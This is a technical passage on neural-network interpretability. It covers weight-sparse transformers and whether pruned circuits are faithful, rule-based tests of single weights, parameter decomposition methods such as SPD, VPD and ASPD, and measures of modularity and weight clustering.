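Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models. In a dense matrix, every input node that survives pruning has an edge to every surviving output node, so ten of each give 100 edges. In a sparse matrix, most of those edges don't exist. A replication in early 2026 counted nodes instead, using new models trained on children's stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was smaller. Counting edges therefore doesn't fully explain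 the advantage, which varies with the task.

Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the network wider improves this trade-off. In the scaling experiments, which used 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, wider networks had better predictions and smaller circuits than narrower ones with the same number of nonzero weights. In a wider network, each unit has fewer of these connections, and there are more ways to arrange them. For example, two nonzero weights can be placed in 6 ways among four positions and in 120 ways among sixteen.

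The most readable of these networks have more parameters in total than the less readable ones, but no more of them are in use. Training on more data, by contrast, improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

A small circuit that performs a task might not be the one the full model uses. The replication tested for this problem and found several signs of it.

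The first was a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary task, a sentence such as "when Rita was tired," should continue with "she", and one about Leo with "he". The nonsense version requires "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A normal language model doesn't do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95 per cent. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes, so the real behaviour was easier to find. But since pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it could also find the wrong circuit for a real one.

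Some nodes also changed roles. One responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. In one circuit, an attention head that normally concentrates on the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. The circuit still worked because the values the head kept were large only at names.

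The most serious result for an audit is that a pruned circuit can behave differently from the full model on new inputs. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The replication pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two methods disagree only when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second method. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched. An auditor who trusted one of them would predict failures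 that the full model doesn't have.

Normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, may be part of the cause. When pruning removes most of the stream's contents, normalization enlarges what is left, so a faint signal can determine the answer. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model led to much larger circuits. These generalized better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this is not a full remedy.

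The author concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and that these results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. One important difference from OpenAI's experiments is that these mostly set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. The author came to think that averages might have been more faithful, but using them gave circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. OpenAI's bracket circuit also predicted the behaviour of the full model, unlike the faulty pronoun circuits.

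The author suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The measure could be causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of a fixed average, and swaps activations that supposedly represent the same thing. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits don't fully pass this test. The author also suggests deleting randomly or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination of deletions.

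Even with a reliable circuit for each of two models, it can be hard to tell whether the circuits are the same. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared a dense model with one that had 75 per cent of its weights at zero, and the two models' lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped heavily. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to chance.

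### Testing one weight at a time

Another test avoids pruned circuits altogether. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper, asks whether a short rule can state when a single weight matters, across all the text a model might read. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model with and without the weight on a large body of text, and find the positions where its predictions change most, measured by KL divergence.
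2. Show those positions to a language model, which writes 100 candidate rules as short computer programs. A typical rule is "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. For each rule, remove the weight everywhere and put it back only where the rule holds. Then do the reverse, putting it back only where the rule does not hold.
4. Score the rules and keep the best one.

Let L(all) be the model's loss with the weight present everywhere, L(none) the loss without it, L(rule) the loss with the weight present only where the rule holds, and L(elsewhere) the loss with it present only where the rule does not hold. Then

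recovery = 1 − [L(rule) − L(all)] / [L(none) − L(all)]

inverse = 1 − [L(elsewhere) − L(all)] / [L(none) − L(all)]

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.002, recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. The rule must also hold at no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always holds would recover everything. A random rule that holds half the time scores about 0.5. In most of the published examples, recovery and inverse add up to almost exactly 1, so the inverse adds little beyond a check on recovery.

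With 100 attempts, one rule may fit the original text by luck, so the researchers scored the chosen rules again on text that the rule-writing model had not seen. In two sparse models, 17 to 35 per cent of the nonzero weights passed a single check, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in two dense models. The stricter "robust" rate counts a weight only if the researchers can also be confident that its score stays above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

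| Model | Training text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| The replication's sparse model | Children's stories | 9.6% |
| The replication's dense model | Children's stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | General text | 0.4% |

The abstract of the full paper gives 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models. That whole range is above the robust rates, so it must come from a looser count, probably one with a lower confidence requirement. The robust rates are safer to quote. The fairest comparison is between the replication's two models, because they learned from the same stories. The sparse model's rate is about six times higher than the other's.

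The scores were also more stable in sparse models. When the researchers repeated the scoring on ten separate samples of text, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation between weights in the sparse models was real rather than sampling noise, compared with 47 per cent in Pythia-70m.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the test, including the kind of rule it allows. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. One weight in OpenAI's model stops it from closing a quotation too early. Rules based only on the current token failed on this weight, scoring −0.98 at best, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a quotation. Rules that could also use the previous eight tokens reached 0.83. The method still cannot express rules about meaning, such as whether a phrase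 refers to a person, so some weights may fail only because their rule cannot be written in this form. Weights with very small effects are also hard to score, because the formulas divide by a number close to zero.

Most importantly, a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. A weight that matters at "import" might raise the probability of a module's name, lower the probability of a bracket or do something else. To find out, an auditor would have to follow its connections, as Gao and colleagues did for the quotation circuit. The paper also argues that the great majority of parameters in sparse models are interpretable if the zeros are counted. This is true but not very informative, because in a network with 999 zeros for every nonzero weight, 99.9 per cent of the weights would count as interpretable before anyone examined them.

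### The cost, and what to do about dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because scattered nonzero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that the hardware multiplies fastest. Gao and colleagues put the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations a second for multiplying dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion for other work. When fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero, skipping the zeros on the slower circuits is worthwhile, but training still has to compute slopes for all the weights to decide which ones to keep. Many units also go dead during training and contribute nothing.

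Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models of this type will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that companies are unlikely to build their most capable models this way. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described both the inefficiency and the size limit as unsolved.

Limiting activations instead of weights may be less demanding. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 units in each MLP block, of which only 8 can be active at a time. Another language model wrote a description of each of 100 units and used it to predict when the unit would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for units in a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.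 In 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 units reproduced at least 95 per cent of the probability the model gave to its answer, and the median circuit had 12 units. The method makes units easier to describe but doesn't reduce the number of weights behind each one, because each unit still takes input from all 256 channels of the residual stream through dense weights.

These models must all be trained from scratch, whereas an auditor usually has to examine a dense model that already exists. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They found the channel for quotation type in the sparse model, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model was then much more likely to close the text with a single quote. A second example, on when to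 end a line of code with a colon, worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

Making only the attention blocks sparse, after ordinary training, takes less compute than training a whole network to be sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that this preserved the original loss and made circuits orders of magnitude smaller than in dense models. The paper also cautions against treating those circuits as complete explanations.

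In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave the model as it is and approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse ones, A and B. Each intermediate number in the product depends on a few inputs through A and affects a few outputs through B, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. The method used less than 1 per cent of the data that competing methods needed for equally accurate replacements, and its circuits generally needed fewer connections to reproduce a behaviour. They applied it to a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with about 27 billion parameters, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2. When they replaced all 48 at once, small errors built up, so they had to retrain the nonzero values in the sparse matrices. The resulting circuits therefore belong to a close copy of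 GPT-2 rather than to the original model, whose matrices are still dense.

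## Dividing a network's parameters into working parts

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of a trained dense network into components without changing the network. The components add up to the original weights and are chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. A single weight can belong to many components at once.

Suppose a layer multiplies two activations by a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the activations are always a multiple of (1, 1) or of (1, −1). The matrix is the sum of two simpler ones, but reading its four weights one at a time doesn't show that the layer performs two different operations, because all four are used on every input.

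| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Part A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Part B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Part A adds the two activations, doubles the sum and sends it to both outputs. Part B subtracts the second activation from the first and sends the difference to one output and its negative to the other. On (1,1) the difference is zero, so B outputs zero, and on (1,−1) A outputs zero because the sum is zero. The top left weight, 3, combines 2 from A and 1 from B, so it doesn't have a separate function.

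Each part is a rank-one matrix, called a subcomponent. It has a reading direction V and a writing direction U, and the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in U times the j-th number in V. However large the matrix, a subcomponent reduces the incoming activations to a single number and outputs U multiplied by that number. The four input weights of the XOR network already form one subcomponent, which reads x1 + x2 and writes it to both hidden units, so there is no need to divide the credit between the two inputs' weights.

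The matrix can be split in infinitely many other ways. Its left and right columns, each padded with zeros, are also rank-one matrices that add up to the original, but with this split every input in the example requires both parts. The best split therefore depends on the activations that occur in the network and what people want from the parts, as well as on the weights.

### Four conditions

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, want a decomposition to meet four conditions:

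- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Removing the unneeded components in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output the same.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Methods for dividing a network's parameters into working parts are based on the assumption that the network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If it did, there would be no separable parts to find.

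The words "in any combination" rule out a decomposition that is only a lookup table of the training data. For each training input, one could invent a component that gives the right output on its own, and declare it needed for that input and no other. A leftover component, which is never needed, would then make the components sum to the original weights. Someone could write this decomposition without looking inside the network, and it would give no information about new inputs.

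The smallest example is a network with one weight, y = 2x, and three training inputs. The lookup table has three components of 2, one for each input, and a leftover of −4.

| Components kept on the first input | Their sum | Output correct? |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | Yes |
| Only the input's own | 2 | Yes |
| Its own and one other | 4 | No |
| Its own and the leftover | −2 | No |

The problem appears only when a tester removes some, but not all, of the unneeded components. The correct decomposition has a single component, equal to 2, which every input needs.

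The same condition lets an auditor combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together must still give the right output on both. The auditor could then build explanations of single inputs into an account of a whole class of inputs, which is usually the goal.

It also handles parts that cancel each other out, as the XOR network's two output weights do on the input (1,1). Removing only one of them changes the output, so both count as needed.

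### From whole-network components to single directions

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They reasoned that knowledge such as "the sky is blue" may be scattered over many units and layers but still correspond to one direction in the space of all the parameters. Removing that direction should change nothing on inputs that don't involve this knowledge.

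In APD, each component was a full set of weights, as large as the network. For each batch of inputs, the program used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered and kept the highest-scoring ones. It then ran the network with only those components and trained them to reproduce the original output. Further losses made the components add up to the original weights and kept their rank low. In tests on three toy networks with known mechanisms, APD recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One was the superposition network of Elhage and colleagues, in which each component handled one feature.

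APD was impractical for anything larger. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list three reasons. First, storing a hundred components took a hundred times the memory of the network. Second, the user had to choose in advance how many components to keep, and only a narrow range of settings worked. Third, APD used gradients to measure importance, and they are often a poor measure, as they were for the bias that keeps h2 off in the XOR network. APD also tried only one combination of components per input, keeping the top scorers and removing the rest, so it had no direct protection against lookup tables.

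Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published in June 2025, replaced APD's full-size components with rank-one subcomponents, each confined to a single matrix, and its gradient estimates with a small trained function that predicts how far each subcomponent can be removed on a given input. During training, SPD removed random amounts of the subcomponents predicted to be unneeded, so that any combination of removals could occur. It recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones on which APD had failed. Because each subcomponent covers only one direction in one matrix, someone still has to group those that work together.

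When the team moved on to language models, random removal was too weak a test. A decomposition could do well on average even though an optimizer could find removals that made its predictions worse than random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from April 2026, therefore trains against removals chosen to do damage. It also adds a penalty that encourages each subcomponent to do only one job, because in some runs a subcomponent had taken on two unrelated jobs, one when its reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

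### How VPD finds the subcomponents

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = U1·V1ᵀ + U2·V2ᵀ + … + UC·VCᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to cover. The sum is therefore always exact, and training pushes Δ towards zero. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for one per feature when features are in superposition.

Each training step works as follows:

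1. The original network processes some text, and the program records its activations and predictions.
2. A second network, the causal importance function, takes those activations and gives every subcomponent a number g at every token position. A g of 0 means that the subcomponent is removable there, and a g of 1 means that it is not.
3. The program multiplies each subcomponent by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)·r, where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact). Δ always has a g of 0.
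4. The network runs again with the masked weights, and the program measures the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the subcomponents and the causal importance function to reduce a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it measures | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence when r is random | Removable in any combination |
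| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence when an optimizer chooses r to do the most damage | Removable in any combination |
| Importance | Sum of g^p over all subcomponents | Few needed per input |
| Frequency | Sum of g^p · log2(1 + the subcomponent's total g^p over the batch) | Simple |
| Remainder | Average squared entry of Δ | Add up to the weights |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When p is 2, a subcomponent with a g of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the importance loss, but when p is 0.4, it adds about 0.4. The loss therefore penalizes small values of g lightly at first and later pushes them to zero.

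Splitting a subcomponent that does two jobs lowers the frequency loss. Suppose a subcomponent has a g of 1 at 1,000 positions, 500 for each job. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job leaves the importance loss at 1,000 but reduces the frequency loss from about 9,970 to about 8,970.

Only U, V and Δ describe the original network's weights. The causal importance function is a separate network. In the team's main experiment, it was an eight-layer transformer. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helped to explain. Nobody has interpreted this second network, so an auditor would have to check its importance estimates by removing subcomponents and looking at the original network's output.

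### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The model in that experiment has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are outside the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. The team trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text and code, and then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 stayed in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent, at each token position.

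Dividing the matrices into subcomponents reduces how much an analyst must examine for one prediction. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on its matrix, so 205 of them take between about 315,000 and 790,000. All 9,972 take between 15 and 38 million, roughly as many as the matrices contain.

Many subcomponents have recognizable roles. In the second layer's attention block, one responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to the openings of scientific papers. Others are needed almost everywhere, including two that work as a pair and are needed at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions. Together they make the model attend to the last few tokens, and they do this across several attention heads, so an analyst who studied a single head would have seen only part of the mechanism. When the team removed the layer's query subcomponents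 one at a time, only removing the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

To measure how coherent the subcomponents' roles are, the team gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent is needed and one on which it isn't, and asked it to identify the exception. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. After the team discarded cases with a g below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, which are more readable replacements for MLP blocks.

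VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, a fault of transcoders in which a larger set of features breaks a general feature into narrow ones. The team repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (using a different count of live subcomponents from the one above). In the transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. The condition on removal should have this effect on VPD, because narrow copies of a general mechanism would interfere with one another when a mask left several of them on.

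A decomposition is less stable from one run to the next than an ordinary transcoder. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated theirs with different random starts and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. Untrained subcomponents score about 0.13, and ordinary transcoders reach 0.61 to 0.81. The researchers are not sure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. That would fit the finding by Méloux and colleagues that even tiny networks have thousands of possible explanations. Two auditing teams could therefore trace the same output to rather different lists of parts.

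### Transcoders under the same conditions

The team also replaced all four MLP blocks with either transcoders or the needed subcomponents and measured how much the model's loss rose. For any given number of active parts, the loss rose less with VPD, under all three ways of counting them. The team acknowledges that the comparison is arguably unfair to the transcoders, because they trained VPD to preserve the model's final predictions, while the transcoders learned to copy each block's output separately.

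So they trained new transcoders on the final predictions. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. When the transcoders received the original activations in both training and testing, the best ones raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD, and VPD no longer had an overall lead.

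The transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Those trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received one another's errors, and those trained with errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs. They apparently learned to compensate for one another instead of copying the blocks. VPD's loss increases stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. An auditor would probably accept a somewhat larger error for this stability, because a part that compensates for errors elsewhere can mislead them about what the original block does.

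### Removing what the model supposedly doesn't need

The model does noticeably worse when it runs with only the subcomponents it needs, so the decomposition is imperfect. The team measured the gap by how much of its original training the full model had needed to reach the same loss as this reduced version.

| What is kept | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
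| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the subcomponents whose g is above zero, the model gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability than the original does, on a geometric average. The original model had reached the same loss after less than an eighth of its training, so what it learned afterwards is largely missing from the explanation. The only comparable figure the team found is 10 per cent, for a different method that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD compares well, since it replaces every layer, but the two models differ so much in size that the comparison is loose.

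The team could have made the last two rows of the table look almost perfect by training on those masks directly, but chose not to because lookup tables would pass the same test.

Removals chosen by an optimizer do far more damage. The optimizer adjusts only the masks of subcomponents that the model supposedly doesn't need, and the result depends on how many steps it takes.

| Optimizer steps | KL divergence from the original model |
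|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. From 160 steps onward, the masked model does much worse than that because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Parts labelled "unneeded" are therefore not safe to remove in every combination.

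Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, idle mechanisms still add a little interference. Suppose 100 of them each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some activation. Most of the interference cancels, so the total is usually around 0.1. If an optimizer removes all the negative ones, the total becomes about 0.5, but few people would conclude that all 100 mechanisms are necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the removals someone would realistically make, on the inputs where they would make them. They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer, but think much greater robustness is achievable.

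The reply is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, but it doesn't fully explain away the figures in the table. The team had already restricted the optimizer to one set of masks per batch of 128 texts so that it would find systematic flaws instead of exploiting interference on a single input. It still found masks that wrecked the model. An auditor who wants to claim that a component played no part in a decision also needs that component to stay irrelevant when other unneeded components change.

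### Rewriting a subcomponent by hand

Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, so in principle someone can change what it writes without changing when it acts. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this to make a model replace every emoticon, such as :) or ;), with a surprised face, :o, without changing its other predictions. A simple rule about the colon would not work, because colons have many other uses.

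They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of them:

new W = W − U·Vᵀ − α·u·Vᵀ

Here u is the direction that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula replaces what the subcomponent used to write with "o". The second minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's reading is negative at emoticons, so subtracting raises the score. The edited model predicted "o" after the start of an emoticon, as intended.

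For comparison, the team trained two LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a weight matrix, using gradient descent while keeping the original weights fixed. They trained both to predict "o" in the same places and leave other predictions unchanged. The adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed predictions around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed predictions on other text more. The adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

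Conventional training beat the hand edit when there were enough examples. In this experiment, though, the team relied on the decomposition to get those examples, using the subcomponent to find emoticons in the data. The hand edit was also the first technique they tried. But they call the task "cherry picked": they chose it because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. It is unclear how many other behaviours are confined to a few subcomponents. The advantage of the hand edit is that its author can say exactly what changed and when the change takes effect, which is harder with an adapter.

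### Decomposing only what an auditor asks about

Suppose the runway-sign network that misread a red sign on a foggy morning had a decomposition like this. An investigator could list the components the network needed for that image and look up the other images that need each one. They could then remove or rewrite a suspect component and check whether other signs kept their labels. This would provide causal traceability to components rather than to raw weights. Each weight is the sum of contributions from all the subcomponents of its matrix, which may number in the thousands.

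The list would show which components mattered but not how they combined. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained how subcomponents interact at a nonlinear unit. They drew attribution graphs of how strongly subcomponents influence one another, but the graphs change greatly with the pruning method. They have also not yet applied VPD to image networks.

An investigator studying one misread sign doesn't need to decompose the whole network. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) splits only the mechanisms that handle a chosen set of target inputs into subcomponents. Everything else in each matrix goes into a single catch-all component, whose complexity is not restricted. Training uses two streams of text. On target text, an optimizer tries to degrade the network's performance by removing the catch-all components, so the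 subcomponents must work without them. On ordinary text, the catch-all components stay fully on.

The second stream makes the parts safe to remove. Training on only the target inputs constrains each subcomponent in the directions those inputs use and leaves it arbitrary in the others. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a version this way, it reproduced the target outputs, but removing any of its subcomponents badly disrupted the output on other text.

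They applied the targeted method to the same four-layer model, targeting only code in CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages. This took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of these alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English, it mostly predicted "the". The subcomponents are clearly specific to CSS, but a divergence of 0.6 is too large to call the copy exact.

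They also targeted just two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". In a larger model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its token tables, the method found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered for only one of the two lines, and removing them erased that line's completion while changing predictions on other text by a KL divergence of less than 0.01.

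Then they swapped the writing directions of two matched pairs of subcomponents. The model now completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code, and its other predictions hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the best of many attempts. The swap is better evidence than a successful removal, because training had never rewarded subcomponents for being swappable, as it had for being removable.

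Vigouroux and Sharkey admit that short memorized phrases are easy to edit, and broader knowledge will probably be harder. Backup mechanisms are a more serious problem for an auditor. Every version of parameter decomposition searches for the smallest sufficient set of parts, so it can list one mechanism as needed and leave its backup in the catch-all component. An auditor who removed the listed mechanism might then find the behaviour still there. Vigouroux and Sharkey made a preliminary study of this problem but consider it far from settled.

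### Larger models

VPD's developers described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about" in the post that announced it, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Results from September 2026 make this look optimistic. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) retrained VPD on one matrix in each of three existing models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. They compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), using a similar intruder-detection test.

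| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were no easier to recognize than random collections of text, and no better for editing than random components. To test editing, Cao and colleagues chose a feature of the matrix's output and removed the components that seemed to affect it most. In Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD's components was 6.7 times as well focused on the chosen feature as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD's.

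ASPD trains a matrix's active components to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD trains its subcomponents using the model's final predictions, which may come dozens of layers later. ASPD also links each component to one feature of the residual stream, so the component is active exactly when the feature is. An analyst can then describe a component by the information it reads or writes.

The comparison may underrate VPD. Its developers warn that the penalty on importance and the two learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same VPD loss settings for all three models. However, their conclusions did not change when they adjusted the penalty automatically or used a stricter definition of "active". Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD improved its scores only a little. Until VPD's developers decompose a model of this size, it is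 hard to say how much of the failure is due to the method rather than the tuning.

ASPD also drops two of the four conditions. Its components don't have to add up to the original weights, and training doesn't check that unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped both conditions because the corresponding losses had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. But the lookup table for y = 2x would satisfy ASPD's requirement to reproduce the output. A real ASPD decomposition has far too few components to memorize billions of tokens. It could still break a general mechanism into narrow pieces, though, and its losses don't directly prevent this. Its good editing results are somewhat reassuring because those edits changed the real weights.

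The team then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. Revisiting the task of finishing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name, they found components that match known steps in the circuit for that task, such as detecting that a name has appeared twice. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that steers the model away from the repeated name. But earlier research had shown them which attention heads to examine. About 32 components are active in each matrix at every token position, or about 2,300 across the model, so an auditor without that guidance would have many candidates to check.

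## What makes a network modular, and how to test it

Parameter decomposition finds components that can involve every weight in a matrix. But engineers usually use "module" to mean a part of a system that they can locate, with its own job and few connections to the rest. If a network had such modules, an investigator could first ask which one failed, then which weights were responsible.

### Structure and function

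A network has structural modularity if its parts are densely connected within themselves and sparsely connected to one another. It has functional modularity if each part does a distinct job, so that removing one harms that job and little else. Designers can build modules in before training, as Dmitriev and colleagues did with the two networks of their runway-sign reader. Modules can also emerge during training.

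Either kind of modularity can occur without the other. For example, two copies of the XOR network can be placed side by side and their outputs averaged. The copies share their inputs and their output but have no connections between them, so they are clearly separate structures. Yet both do the same job on every input. Removing one changes the outputs from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, which halves every output that wasn't already zero.

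The reverse is true of the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which parameter decomposition split into an adding part and a subtracting part. Removing either part doesn't affect what the other does, but both use all four weights, so dividing the units into groups can't separate them.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested how far separate structure leads to separate function. They trained networks of two recurrent modules with 25 units each. Each module receives one handwritten digit and has to recognise it, but the right answer also depends on whether the two digits have the same parity (both odd or both even). Ideally, the modules would need to exchange only one bit.

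They measured structure with Q, a standard score that takes the share of connections lying inside modules and subtracts the share expected by chance. If two equal modules have all their internal connections and a fraction p of the possible connections between them, then

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2

so Q cannot exceed 0.5. They measured function in three ways:

- Probing: train a second network to read a digit from one module's activations. A specialised module should reveal only its own digit.
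- Ablation: train a reader on both modules together, then mask one module and see which digit the reader can no longer identify.
- Correlation: hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and check how much a module's activations change.

All three tests showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4. By the formula, such a network has fewer than a ninth of the possible connections between its modules, or about 69 out of 625 from one module to the other. Specialisation rose sharply only when hardly any connections between the modules were left. It was also stronger when resources were scarce and weaker when the two digits tended to be equal, since information about one digit is then also information about the other. These are toy networks, but they show that a high structural score doesn't guarantee that modules do distinct jobs.

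### Clustering the weights

In most networks, nobody has marked out the modules in advance. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for them in trained image classifiers as follows:

1. Treat each unit as a point and each weight as a line between two points, as thick as the weight's absolute value.
2. Use a standard algorithm, spectral clustering, to divide the points into a chosen number of clusters with little thickness running between them. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so the algorithm settles for an approximate one.
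3. Score the division with the normalised cut, or n-cut.
4. Shuffle the weights within each layer at random, cluster the shuffled network and compare the scores.

The n-cut adds up one fraction for each cluster:

n-cut = sum over clusters of [ weight of connections leaving the cluster / total weight of connections at all its units ]

For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the best two clusters each pair an input with the output it affects most. Each unit's connection weights add up to 3 + 1 = 4, so the total for each two-unit cluster is 8. Connections with a total weight of 2 leave each cluster, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that crosses its boundary, which is a quarter here. The clusters don't correspond to the matrix's two operations, adding and subtracting.

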